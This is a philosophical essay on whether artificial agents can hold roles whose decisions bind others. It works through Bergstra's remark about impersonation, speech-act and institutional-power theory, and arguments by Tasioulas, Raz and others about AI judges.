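# Whether artificial agents can hold roles with authority, and what happens when they pass for human decision-makers

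## The argument that artificial agents lack authority in a role

Some decisions take effect because of the position of whoever issues them. When someone buys a used car, the dealer hands over the keys and the bank transfers the money because the buyer has signed the contract. A judge's ruling or a city's building permit works the same way, but more people have to accept it. An artificial agent is a computer program that selects and carries out actions by itself, and computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have asked whether such a program could hold a position that gives its decisions this kind of effect. In 2012, Jan Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, answered that he found this hard to imagine unless the program impersonates a human being. His answer relies on a theory of decisions that he had begun to set out the year before.

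### What Bergstra counts as a decision

Bergstra (2011), in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, defines a decision more narrowly than the everyday sense of a choice. It is an act, at a particular time and place, by which an agent in a role issues a lasting record that it expects to help bring about its intentions. He calls the act decision taking and the record the decision outcome. A verdict or a written release of funds can be a decision outcome, and Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, gives the signed contract for a car as another example.

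The outcome of a decision is a piece of information, and it takes effect only when other people read it and act on it. Bergstra (2011), in *Decision Taking as a Service*, argues that they act on it because they acknowledge the role of the decision taker. In a car sale, for example, the buyer does not get the car if a passer-by signs as the seller, because the passer-by does not hold that role. When nobody knows the role in which an agent issued an outcome, Bergstra calls what remains "a mere speech act".

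Decision taking is also only the last step of decision making, which Bergstra equates with decision preparation plus decision taking. Everything that fixes the content of the outcome, from inspecting the car to drafting the terms, belongs to preparation. Bergstra's doubt about artificial agents concerns only decision taking, so it doesn't rule out a program doing all of the preparation, down to the final wording. *Decision Taking for Selling Thread Startup* (Bergstra, 2012) describes the sale of a house in this way. A broker runs the sale and turns to the owner only when a decision is needed. Both are human, but Bergstra models the broker as the mechanical and predictable party and the owner as a component that the process consults.

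Most of what agents do involves no decision in this sense. A driver who sees a traffic light turn red has to work out whether to stop and how hard to brake, or whether to carry on and at what speed. Bergstra calls this action determination, which means finding out what to do next and doing it straight away. It produces no record for anyone else to act on. If the same driver later signs a form instructing a dealer to fit a phone kit in the car, that is a decision. The distinction doesn't depend on the stakes, since braking at the light may save a life and the phone kit probably won't.

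Bergstra admits that one can draw the line here only with a "sufficiently exotic" definition. On his account, animals take no decisions because they leave no meaningful records. National elections and most parliamentary votes are not decisions either, because a large group has no intentions of its own. Yet a statute binds people whether or not the vote that passed it was a decision in Bergstra's sense, so software's output might still bind people even if software cannot take decisions in that sense. Only the part of his argument about roles bears on binding force.

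### The claim of 2012

The claim about authority takes up one sentence and a footnote in a paper Bergstra wrote for the retirement of a colleague, Frans Groen. Groen had worked on sensors for autonomous machines, including colour vision that helps a driverless car avoid obstacles off the road. Part of Bergstra's tribute is that all of this work is useful without any decision taking, because a car that steers round a rock is determining an action. The longest part of the paper is about a dispute over whether to return the Hedwige polder, a piece of reclaimed Dutch farmland, to the tides. Bergstra offers no argument for the claim about authority and does not come back to it, so it is a passing remark that nobody should cite as a finding.

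The remark is the second of two reasons why Bergstra considers decision taking an advanced feature for software agents, "though not an inaccessible feature". The first reason has to do with records. An agent that takes decisions must keep explicit track of its intentions and expectations, and both it and the agents around it must base what they do on a stock of decision outcomes that they can inspect. A designer can build software like that. Bergstra's point is only that software can behave intelligently without it. As an obstacle this is slight, because it concerns what designers may leave out, and a designer who wants the feature can put it in. Bergstra himself uses the phrase "artificial decision taking", shortly afterwards, for software that produces intermediate pieces of information on the way to an action. (Whether a stored goal amounts to an intention is a harder question, and he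 does not go into it there.)

The second reason is the one about roles. A decision taker must act in a role that gives its outcomes weight for other agents, and Bergstra finds it "hard to imagine" that a piece of software could have a role with authority, unless the software "impersonates" a human who has one. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An agent takes a decision only if it acts in a role that gives its decision outcomes weight for other agents.
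2. A role gives outcomes that weight only if it carries authority.
3. It is hard to imagine an artificial agent acting in a role with authority, unless it impersonates a human who acts in such a role.
4. So it is hard to imagine an artificial agent taking a decision, unless it impersonates a human who acts in such a role.

Premise 1 follows from Bergstra's definition, so anyone who rejects it is not talking about decisions in his sense. He leaves premise 2 unstated, moving from "weight" in one sentence to "authority" in the next as if the two were the same. They are the same if authority means accepted authority, which an agent has when others treat its directives as binding. But if authority means that the agent is entitled to compliance, premise 2 is false, since people have often obeyed officials who had no right to their posts.

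The argument therefore depends on premise 3. On the thinner sense of authority, this premise is a claim about how people and institutions respond to machines, and what a computer scientist could or could not easily picture in 2012 is weak evidence about that. The footnote also makes it far from clear what the premise means.

### Two readings of "impersonates"

In the footnote, Bergstra considers only artificial agents that every agent they interact with perceives as artificial. This restriction is odd for a sentence about impersonation, because impersonating someone ordinarily means passing for them, and an agent cannot do that if everyone perceives it as artificial. Either Bergstra uses "impersonate" in an unusual sense, or the footnote does not cover the whole sentence.

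If the "unless" clause covers the whole sentence, then an agent must be able to impersonate someone openly, as an actor plays a king. In this kind of impersonation, which can be called open substitution, the artificial agent does the work of a human role-holder (the person whom an institution's rules recognise as occupying the role), and everyone affected knows that it is artificial. For example, a car dealer might let a program sign contracts in the sales manager's name, with a notice to that effect on every page. On this reading Bergstra can grant that the program's signature has authority, but that authority belongs to the sales manager's role and not to the program. His claim is then that no artificial agent holds a role with authority in its own right. Refuting it would require a position whose rules name the program itself as the holder, with no human whose part it plays. Automation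 that works in an official's name would not be a counterexample, however common it was, because the "unless" clause already allows for it.

On a second reading, the footnote covers only the first half of the sentence, and "unless" introduces a different sort of agent. "Impersonates" then has its usual meaning of covert impersonation, in which others act on the artificial agent's outcomes because they believe it is the human role-holder, as customers would if they thought the sales manager had signed. An agent known to be artificial would get no authority from a role, not even borrowed authority, and could get around this only by concealing what it is. This is a much stronger claim about people than the first reading makes. A single office whose staff and public knowingly treat a program's output as binding would refute it. The program with the notice on every page would be such a counterexample,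 though it is consistent with the claim on the first reading.

The covert reading also fits badly with the rest of the theory. Bergstra's 2011 definition requires "a true role, and not merely a name for it", and a program that passes for the sales manager has only the name. He also lists errors that can occur when an agent takes a decision, and one is that the agent does not play its stated role. So people would act on the contract as if a decision had been taken, but the covert impersonator's own act would be a faulty decision at best. If so, the exception in step 4 fails, because deception would produce the effects of authority without the true role that decision taking requires.

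Bergstra's 2012 paper does not settle whether he meant covert impersonation or open substitution. The ordinary meaning of the verb favours covert impersonation, while the footnote's position at the end of the sentence favours open substitution. His conclusion that decision taking is within the reach of artificial agents also favours open substitution, because if impersonation is always covert, no agent within the footnote's limits can use the exception, and it is difficult to see how such an agent would get a role. The conclusion is only slight evidence, however, since Bergstra wrote "hard to imagine", which is weaker than "impossible".

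On either reading, the claim leaves out many cases, because the footnote limits it to those where *all* the agents concerned perceive the artificial agent as artificial. If the dealer's staff know that a program signs the contracts and the customers do not, the claim does not cover that program. Such mixed cases are probably the usual ones when an organisation uses a program in this way, since the people who install it know what it is.

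### Where Bergstra's other work points the other way

The general theory of 2011 seems to accept artificial decision takers, though how far is not entirely clear. Bergstra observes that human beings cannot time their decisions precisely and that "Faster decision taking must be automated", which implies that people consider some machine or software agent to play the role of a decision maker. But he writes "decision maker", and in his vocabulary making a decision includes preparing it. In a late footnote to the same paper, he also imagines a decision taker who has instructions for computing the outcome. If the decision taker works through them by hand, the result is a decision "without hesitation". If a machine runs them outside the decision taker's immediate control, Bergstra thinks one may prefer to regard the result as an implicit decision, "or even as no decision at all", although the instructions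 and the resulting text could be identical in the two cases. He rightly concedes that the concepts become less clear at this point.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bergstra gives up the sharp line. His full definition has fifteen attributes, two of them optional, including the role, the procedure followed, the addressees, and the agent's public and private expectations. An event with all of them is a decision to the highest degree, say 1, and an event with only an outcome scores 0. Most things lie somewhere between, and different groups may disagree about where. A program that issues permits to named applicants by a prescribed procedure, with reasons attached, would have many of the attributes even if its role were doubtful. Nobody can calculate its score, because Bergstra assigns no weights, and the role may well count for more than the rest. But if being a decision is a matter of degree, the "only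 if" in premise 1 is too strict, and an artificial agent without a secure role might still take decisions of a lesser degree.

Bergstra's work on decision taking as a service goes further towards showing how such an agent could come by a role. He argues that an organisation can, within limits, hand decisions to an outsider. His examples include a jury that awards a prize on an organisation's behalf, a court, an auctioneer, and a mountain guide who takes over part of a client's decisions for the length of a trip. The organisation's governing body, which he distinguishes from its day-to-day management, hands over a defined family of decisions for a limited time. Management then accepts the outsider's outcomes as if they were its own, and can undo them no more easily than its own. The outsider keeps its decision-taking role only while it has the "authority and steady support" of the governing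 body. Without that, it is a consultant, who can only suggest outcomes for management to adopt.

Bergstra's examples of outsiders are people and groups of people, not programs, and he describes the full-scale version of the scheme as a thought experiment. Still, the outcomes get their weight from the governing body, and it doesn't seem to matter whether the outsider is a person or a program. The same software could be a consultant in an organisation whose management was free to ignore it and a decision taker in one whose management was not.

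Bergstra also relaxes the requirement of intentions. Because an outsider pursues somebody else's aims, it may "pretend intentions" that are not quite its own, provided that it intends to serve the client's interests consistently. A sceptic about machines can question whether a program could have that intention and, since the outsider shares responsibility for the consequences, whether a program can be responsible for anything. The arrangement must also be temporary. Bergstra holds that an organisation that permanently transferred its decision taking would lose its independence, so the model does not support a permanent artificial official.

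A related idea comes from his work with Mark Burgess on promise theory, which describes cooperation between autonomous agents in terms of what they promise one another. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2014) gives the example of a government that decides to go to war. The declaration takes effect only because the military staff have already promised to carry out decisions of that type, and their subordinates have promised to follow orders. Bergstra had earlier argued similarly about sales that promises from other agents make the consequences of a decision predictable, and that there is no decision unless the decision taker considers them predictable enough.

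If a role gets its authority from people's promises, people could in principle make the same promises about a program's outputs. The theory does not distinguish between kinds of agent. *Promise Theory* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019) has a section headed "No special status for humans", and *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies the same principles to people, hardware, software and artificial intelligence. This makes an artificial agent in a role with authority much easier to imagine, but it does not show that anyone would or should make such promises to a machine.

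In *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing*, Bergstra (2013) describes two versions of a case in which an agent decides to use a certain computer program. In the first, the agent issues a record for others to act on, and the agent's role gives the record authority. This agent may be a person, an informal body or a formal committee. In the second, the decision stays in the agent's mind and guides only its own later conduct, so nobody else has to comply. Here Bergstra allows that the agent is a person "or perhaps an artificial agent". He does not conclude that artificial agents lack authority in a role.

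He also insists in that paper that a role is "another matter than trust altogether". Everybody's trust would not be enough to give a program a role, and an official keeps his role even if nobody trusts him. The 2011 definition only begins to explain what puts an agent in a role. According to Bergstra, one can determine an agent's role only with a model of the surrounding social structure or organisation in mind, and he does not supply that model.

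## How a role makes a decision binding on others

Long before Bergstra wrote, philosophers and lawyers had tried to explain what puts someone in a role and how the role comes to bind other people. Computer scientists have turned several of their answers into formal models. A small purchase shows how these answers fit together. Suppose that a city needs road salt for the winter. Suppliers bid through the city's purchasing website, and one of them then receives a notice of award from the same site. Any of four senders could be behind that notice:

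- a purchasing officer whose post includes the power to award contracts of this size
- a clerk in the same office, whose login lets her press the award button although nobody has authorised her to use it
- a program to which the city council has openly given the power to award salt contracts
- an impostor, human or artificial, who has logged in with the officer's stolen password

The supplier may read the same words in all four cases. In its scheme for comparing institutions, *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) notes that a bid, a licence and a rumour can have the same content but differ in force. A document usually distinguishes the officer from the clerk. FELP's *procurement authority*, British guidance on purchasing for educational institutions, recommends that an institution set out in detail how much money each person may commit. Orders above that limit need approval from someone with more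 authority.

### The right person in the right procedure

The British philosopher J. L. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, observed that people often speak in order to do something and not to report it. A man who writes in his will that he leaves his watch to his brother is not describing a gift, because writing those words is how he makes it. A notice of award works in the same way. It makes little sense to ask whether the notice is true, but one can ask whether it succeeded in awarding anything. Austin listed six conditions for success:

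- A.1: People accept a procedure that has a conventional effect and in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances.
- A.2: The people and circumstances in the case at hand are the right ones for that procedure.
- B.1: Everyone taking part carries out the procedure correctly.
- B.2: They also carry it out completely.
- Γ.1: If the procedure presupposes certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants have them.
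- Γ.2: The participants later behave accordingly.

If an act breaks one of the A or B conditions, Austin calls it a misfire, and it is void. His example is a wedding at which the ship's purser officiates instead of the captain. The clerk's notice and the impostor's both misfire because each comes from the wrong person under A.2. Austin also imagines a man who walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle and announces a name, although nobody chose him to do it. The ship does not get the name. One could say that he lacked the capacity to name it, or that he skipped the part of the procedure in which he got himself appointed. Austin thought the choice between these descriptions made no difference in theory, but the second is useful for programs because it implies that an unappointed program, like the unappointed man, lacks an appointment, which better software would not supply.

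Acts that break only a Γ condition, which Austin calls abuses, still take effect. Someone who promises with no intention of keeping his word has still promised. Austin argues that if a promise were only the outward sign of an inward act, a cheat could get out of any promise by pointing to his state of mind. Bergstra's theory makes intentions part of the definition of a decision, but on Austin's account, a program without intentions would at worst issue awards that were hollow but still binding.

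Austin's six conditions apply only to words used seriously, so he sets aside what an actor says on stage. A sceptic could argue that everything a program produces is like an actor's lines, but the comparison seems weak in the salt case. A theatre audience knows that the play is pretence, whereas a council that installs an awarding program wants suppliers to take the program's notices seriously, and suppliers lose money if they don't.

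### What the notice counts as

Austin assumes in his first condition that procedures have effects. The American philosopher John Searle gave the rules that create these effects a general form: X counts as Y in context C. A piece of paper counts as money within a currency system, and a certain position on a chessboard counts as checkmate. Searle calls such rules constitutive. People could drive without a speed limit, which only regulates driving, but they could not checkmate an opponent without the rules of chess. In the salt case, X is the sending of a notice through the website, Y is the award of the contract, and C is the city's purchasing rules.

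Herzig, Lorini and Troquard's *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* builds this formula into a logic in which an action counts as another action only when an agent performs it in a given role. The logic separates this relation from causation. Pressing the award button causes an email to reach the supplier no matter who presses it, but it counts as an award only if the person pressing it holds the right post. Holding a post is itself an institutional fact, which a physical action cannot change directly. It changes only when an act such as signing a letter of appointment counts as changing it, so an impostor who steals an officer's password does not acquire the officer's role.

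Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who sorted legal relations into types in the 1910s, defined a legal power as the ability to change someone else's legal position by one's own act. The other person is then under a liability, which here means only that their position can be changed. The change need not involve a debt or be unwelcome. Before the award, the supplier has no duty to deliver salt, but its bid allows the officer to impose one. The officer's notice binds both sides by creating that duty and the city's duty to pay.

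A power is also different from a permission. If the city's lawyers have told the officer to award nothing before Friday and he sends the notice on Thursday, he does something forbidden and may be disciplined, but the award can still be valid.

### Institutional power

Hohfeld wrote about law, but clubs and companies have powers of this kind too. In 1996, the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot described a more general institutional power, the capacity to create or change facts within an institution by performing a specified kind of act. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, gives the example of a chairman who closes a meeting by banging a mallet on the table. Anyone in the room can bang the mallet, but the meeting closes only if that person has the power to close it.

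Artikis and colleagues apply the idea to a society of software agents that trade in maps of oil deposits, an example similar to the salt purchase. A "cartographer" calls for proposals to survey a region, "explorers" bid, and the cartographer awards the contract to one of them. Any agent can send any message at any time, but few messages have any force, because agents have no power by default. An explorer has the power to bid only if the cartographer has issued a valid call for a related task, the deadline has not passed, and the explorer has not already made a valid bid in that round. A valid award later obliges the winner to report its results, and the system records a sanction if it fails to.

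The researchers ran these rules through a reasoning program, with one cartographer, three explorers and at most two rounds of bidding. The longest possible run had 22 steps. The program found no run in which an explorer owed a report before receiving an award. This tests whether the rules are consistent, but not whether people would accept an award from such a cartographer, since all the agents involved are software.

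### Ability and power in the model of 2026

A more recent model describes what happens when ability and power come apart. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, represent an institution in two layers. The operational layer is a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up and produce tokens, and an action is possible only while the tokens it needs are in place. An agent *a* is able to do *t* if *a* is one of the agents assigned to *t* and the tokens for *t* are there. The institutional layer is a set *I* of the powers and duties that are active at the moment. Each power covers one or more actions. The act *t* is then legitimate for the agent *a* if and only if:

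*I* contains some power that *a* holds, and that power covers *t*.

Every action also has a list of positions that it switches on, Act(*t*), and a list that it switches off, Deact(*t*). When someone performs *t*, the new institutional state is:

(*I* without Deact(*t*)) together with Act(*t*)

The agent does not appear in this second formula. Whoever performs the action, the state changes in the same way.

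In the salt contract example, *I* at first contains only the officer's power to award the contract. Because the city can award it only once, the award removes that power and adds the supplier's duty to deliver. *I* therefore ends up containing only the supplier's duty, whether the officer or the clerk presses the button. If the clerk presses it, her act is illegitimate, yet the supplier still acquires a duty and the officer loses a power he never used. Marino and colleagues add that their model does not separately determine whether an act without power achieves its intended institutional effect, so the supplier's duty in the model does not show that the clerk made a valid contract.

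In the society that Artikis and colleagues describe, the clerk's notice would have changed nothing, and the officer could still have made the award. They make power a condition of an act having effects, whereas Marino and colleagues use it to assess an act that takes effect anyway. Real institutions fit both models in part. A meeting carries on after a guest bangs the mallet, but a purchasing database will show a contract as awarded whoever clicked, and courts sometimes let the acts of people without authority stand.

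Marino and colleagues also prove that changing an institution's rules does not change what anyone is able to do. In their example, a broker who goes bankrupt loses the power to sell an owner's goods, but he still has the goods and can go on selling them. The city has the same problem if the officer resigns on Friday and his login works until Monday. It has to cancel the login, because a stricter rule would not stop him from using it. The city could also make a clerk's awards legitimate by giving her the power to make them, but Marino and colleagues accept such a change only if there is an independent reason for it. An agent can also have the power without the ability, as when the council's program has the power to award contracts but its server is down.

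The four senders compare as follows.

| Sender of the notice | Able to send it? | Empowered to award? | Will the supplier act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised clerk | Yes, while her login allows it | No | Probably, unless the supplier checks her authority |
| Authorised program | Yes, while it is running | Yes, if the council's rules give it the power | Probably, if the supplier accepts the council's rules |
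| Impostor | Yes, while the password works | No | Probably, until someone discovers the fraud |

The last column is a guess about how people would react and is not part of any of the formal models. Suppliers would plausibly trust the impostor more readily than the authorised program, because the impostor's notice looks like any other, while the program's openly comes from a machine. If so, one cannot tell from people's compliance or reluctance whether a sender had the power to award.

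### How far this answers Bergstra

None of these definitions requires a human being. Herzig and colleagues write that "(human or software) agents" can produce institutional effects by acting in social roles. Artikis and colleagues also ask that others be able to check the conditions for entering a role without looking inside the agent, for instance by inspecting a certificate. In *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021), software agents count as buyers and some of their actions count as payments.

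*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) defines an institution without mentioning its members, then maps agents onto its roles. In its example, children, robots or a mixed team can play football under the same rules. This example supports a weaker conclusion than the contract examples do, because the framework's rules are mostly obligations and constraints. It shows that a robot can hold a role, but not that a robot in that role can bind anyone else.

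This answers part of Bergstra's doubt. Computer scientists had already described in working detail the cartographer, a program that holds its position in its own right, when Bergstra wrote in 2012 that such a program was hard to imagine.

This answer is only partial. Jones, Artikis and Pitt warn in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* that computer scientists often replace a complicated social concept with a convenient symbol and lose track of what they have left out. They criticise a model in which any agent in the role of professor can oblige a student to write a paper, because the model never explains what the ability to exercise that power consists of. Likewise, a formula in which *a* stands for any agent will admit a program simply because nobody wrote a condition to exclude programs. So the idea of an artificial role-holder isn't contradictory, but it doesn't follow that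 a city could create one and get its suppliers to accept it.

A defender of Bergstra could add that people write the rules in all these examples and keep them in force. Searle's work supports this point. In *Social Ontology* (2006), he finds it puzzling that social reality exists only because people think it does, and elsewhere he argues that the same kind of declaration creates and maintains an institution. Cunha and colleagues report that he also holds that nobody could assign a function to a thing unless someone could understand what it was for.

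But dependence on human acceptance does not set programs apart from human officials, since the officer's power to award contracts would also vanish if everyone stopped recognising it. Searle does require that someone understand the function, but this need not be the thing that has it. Banknotes, for example, work without understanding money. An official has more to do than a banknote, so holding a post may call for abilities that having a status does not.

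Rules that authorise one another still depend on people's acceptance. The council's power to appoint a program comes from a further rule. *Governing Governance* (King 2016) models rules of this kind, under which a vote counts as changing other rules. A rule could even let the program amend the purchasing code. But the chain of rules has to end in a procedure that people accept. Austin thought that acceptance was more than general use of a procedure, and that anyone must remain free in principle to reject it. A castaway on a desert island can refuse another's orders, although he would have had to obey the same man as captain of a ship. The models can't show whether people would accept a procedure in which the right "person" is a machine, so answering that question requires evidence about people and institutions.

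Acceptance also varies between contexts. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018, since revised), Boer and Sileno argue that a company that deploys an AI agent to execute financial contracts has put an institutional arrangement into effect, even if it only partly matches the law. The agent's output may count as a commitment in the company's own systems and as something else in court. According to a 2006 legal source quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the common law may not recognise the program as an agent.

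### Three questions about a machine's authority

Whether a program "has authority" is therefore several questions, which can have different answers. One is whether its output is binding, that is, whether it changes other people's rights or duties under the relevant rules. The program's salt award is binding if the supplier must now deliver and the city must now pay.

A binding output does not prove that a machine holds the role. The council could adopt a rule that the program holds the post of awarding agent, or a rule that whatever the program sends counts as the officer's award, which leaves the power with him. The supplier has the same duty under both rules. The difference matters in Marino and colleagues' model, which requires the agent that acts to hold the power itself. If only the officer has the power, the program's award meets this requirement only if the program counts as his instrument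 and he counts as the agent who acts.

Authority is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the moral standing to give people binding reasons to act. Formal legitimacy in the model of Marino and colleagues requires much less. If the council validly empowered a program that always chose the mayor's cousin, all its awards would be formally legitimate.

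## What a role-holder must be able to do

Philosophers have proposed several abilities that anyone doing an official's work must have. Most of them have written about judges, whose decisions can take away people's liberty. The requirements probably differ from role to role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness. The refusal seems wrong if the chatbot screens people for mental health problems, but reasonable if it is a maths tutor. In the same way, an ability that seems essential for passing sentence may be irrelevant to buying road salt.

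### Intending to bind someone

One driver stops because a pedestrian has stepped into the road, and another stops because a traffic officer has raised a hand. Both have a duty to stop, but only the second has received an order. Adams uses this contrast in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* to argue that a command works only if its recipient recognises that the speaker intends to bind them. If the driver takes the raised hand for a joke or a request, the command fails. So if programs have no intentions, a program's notice may give people a reason to act, as the pedestrian does, but it doesn't order them to act.

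How serious this is depends on what an intention involves. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. An awarding program that keeps track of the bids, aims to buy salt cheaply and sends notices accordingly would plausibly qualify. Adams requires a more specific intention, to change the supplier's duties, but a designer could also have the program track who owes what as a result of its messages.

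The supplier can also recognise someone else's intention, here the council's intention that the program's notices bind. The notice then binds, but it is the council that gives the order. The program is more like the traffic officer's whistle and has no role of its own.

### Giving reasons that produced the decision

Litigants expect a judge to explain a ruling. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, bases this expectation on a deliberately modest idea of the rule of law, under which officials must apply the rules they have announced. He thinks the point is to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and plan their lives around the law. To respect that ability fully, a judge must reach a ruling *because* the law requires it, not just reach one that happens to match the law. The judge must also show this to the parties so that they can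 check the reasoning and challenge it.

The American law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas quotes, disagrees, arguing that "what matters is the result, not the process". Volokh would accept an AI judge whose written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. The opinions would have to give reasons that support the result, but these need not be the reasons the program reached it.

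Tasioulas replies with the example of a program that learned to tell pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies. Its answers may have been overwhelmingly correct, but it was relying on whether the picture had snow in it. Similarly, a system called Lex Machina apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court could use a system like this to decide cases and have a second program write a sound legal opinion for each result. Even if every opinion were correct, its reasoning would have played no part in deciding the case.

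This is a good objection to programs that decide cases in that way, but not all programs do. Tasioulas himself suggests that older expert systems, whose rules a programmer can state in ordinary language, might avoid the problem. A current language model can also work through a statute in words before it gives a result. Those words might not be what produces the result, but researchers can investigate this, for example by changing a fact that is decisive in the stated reasoning and seeing whether the result changes.

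Human judges would not always pass such a test either, since their explanations may also be rationalisations. Tasioulas answers that a human judge at least *could* be guided by the law, so people can reasonably hope that judges will be. This separates humans from machines only if no program could ever be guided by legal reasons, which is the point in dispute.

### Answering for the decision

Tasioulas thinks a program could not take responsibility for its rulings, even if the law did produce them, because it cannot consider whether to commit itself to anything. A human judge commits herself to the legal system, to applying its rules faithfully, and to her ruling as the one the rules require. Since she could have withheld each of these commitments, she can take responsibility for the ruling, and the losing party can call on her to answer for it. Litigants may value this even when they think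 she got the case wrong.

One reply is that the people who chose, trained and installed the program can answer for it. Tasioulas accepts this, but he points out that they answer to everyone the system affects for having adopted it, while nobody answers for the decision in any one person's case.

An institution could appoint someone to answer for a program's decisions. If this person examines each case and is free to reject the program's result, she makes the decision and the program only prepares it. If she signs whatever the program produces, she answers for something she did not decide. An institution can therefore supply answerability, but the more fully it does so, the less the program itself holds the role.

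### Having something to lose

Officials can lose their posts, and some face fines or prison. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes on autonomous weapons, argues that because nobody can punish a machine, nobody can hold it responsible.

But some purposes of sanctions don't require anything that can suffer. The city can take away the program's power to award contracts, which prevents further harm. It can also set money aside or buy insurance to compensate suppliers the program wrongly excluded. List proposes such financial arrangements for AI systems, along with operating licences that depend on someone being fit to bear responsibility. Where a system cannot itself be responsible, he would consider making its owners or operators liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault.

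Deterrence and blame are harder to replace. A fine deters a program only if the program takes fines into account, and switching it off doesn't satisfy someone who wants the wrongdoer to feel remorse. But fear of punishment is probably not what makes someone an official. In many countries, judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings and very hard to remove, yet their rulings are still binding.

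List's conditions for responsibility are that an agent can judge right and wrong and act on that judgment, has the information it needs, and controls its choice. He doesn't include openness to sanctions. He also warns against treating something as responsible merely because people want somebody to blame. A hurricane isn't responsible for the enormous damage it may do, even when no human is responsible for it.

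### Being open to the same judgment

A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be a defendant in front of other jurors. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that this possibility makes judgment a form of self-rule, because citizens judge one another. A program never stands trial, and the paper says the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) describes role reversal as a reason to keep humans in some posts even if machines became better at the work in every other respect. It adds that reversible roles make mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

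Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that reversible roles are only a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if reversible roles are meant to stop judges from treating others more harshly than they would accept for themselves, voters, who can all be prosecuted themselves, could decide how severe the program should be. Tasioulas observes that legal rules can provide for mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency. A program could apply such a guideline, although the mercy would come from whoever wrote it.

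Having no human in the role might be an advantage. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated systems can make people freer and more equal by removing the need for officials' discretion, which reduces the domination of some people by others. Their argument is most convincing where the rules are public and the people who write them answer to voters. Otherwise, the discretion may only move from the official to the system's designer.

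The main difficulty with making role-reversibility a condition of authority is that existing courts don't always meet it. A judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner's deportation even though nobody could deport the judge, and the order is not void for that reason. Role-reversibility may be a good ideal for criminal courts, but human judges can evidently have authority without it.

Tasioulas's related idea of reciprocity is consistent with this example. He means that officials and citizens guide themselves by the same law and recognise one another as doing so. In a trial, the parties argue that they kept the law, and the judge's reasons show that she considered their arguments. The judge and the foreigner can do this even though they don't face the same risks. Whether a program could take part depends mostly on whether it can be guided by reasons, so reciprocity largely repeats the earlier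 requirement about reasons. Tasioulas also describes reciprocity as a relation between human beings and between members of a political community, and a program might be neither.

### Raz and authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz began from what an authority does for the people under it. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how it could ever be justified to subject one's will to someone else's. He calls his answer the service conception, and admits that it relies on very few ideas. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions:

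- **Normal justification:** a person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- **Independence:** on the matter in question, acting well on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

A speed limit is a simple case. Drivers already have reasons to avoid killing anyone and to arrive in good time. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, explain that a driver will plausibly do better in the long run by keeping to the limit than by working out the fastest safe speed on each stretch of road. For Raz, the limit is then a preemptive reason, which replaces her own calculation rather than being one more consideration to weigh.

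Placani illustrates the conditions with a yacht club whose board makes rules for the marina. Suppose the board hands the allocation of berths to a program, and each choice is between one safe berth and one unsafe one. The program picks the safe berth 95 times in 100, an experienced member picks it 80 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the program will be right in 19 of those. If the member overrules the program whenever they disagree, she will be right only 80 times, the same as without it. Unless she can spot its mistakes, she should follow it even when it seems wrong to her.

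Neither condition mentions a mind or a conscience, which is why Raz's account seems to favour a reliable machine over a less reliable person. Human officials can be very inconsistent. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases in which chance determined who got which judge, and one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants while another admitted 88 per cent. A program with fixed code would treat identical applications alike, though perhaps all of them wrongly. (A language model may not, since it usually chooses its words partly at random.)

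Raz's account requires more than accuracy. The independence condition fails on some questions, such as whom to marry, because it is better to choose for oneself. Raz also holds that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that apply to its subjects. A program that allocated berths by an irrelevant cue, like the snow in the wolf pictures, would fall short of this standard however good its allocations were. Finally, he thinks a political authority can seldom be legitimate unless people obey it, because much of its value lies in coordinating them. If half the skippers ignored the berthing program, its plan would be of little use to the other half.

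### Knowing that the machine is reliable

Raz also requires that people be able to form a reliable belief that an authority is legitimate. If the berthing program were the best harbour master in the world but people had no way to find that out, they would not be justified in obeying it.

The club can test a program on thousands of past cases before its decisions bind anyone, which is more than any human candidate could work through. In a marina the results are also easy to check, because people can see whether boats collide. In sentencing, there is no list of correct sentences to compare the program's with. Agreement with past judges would show only that the program had learned to imitate them, including any biases they had.

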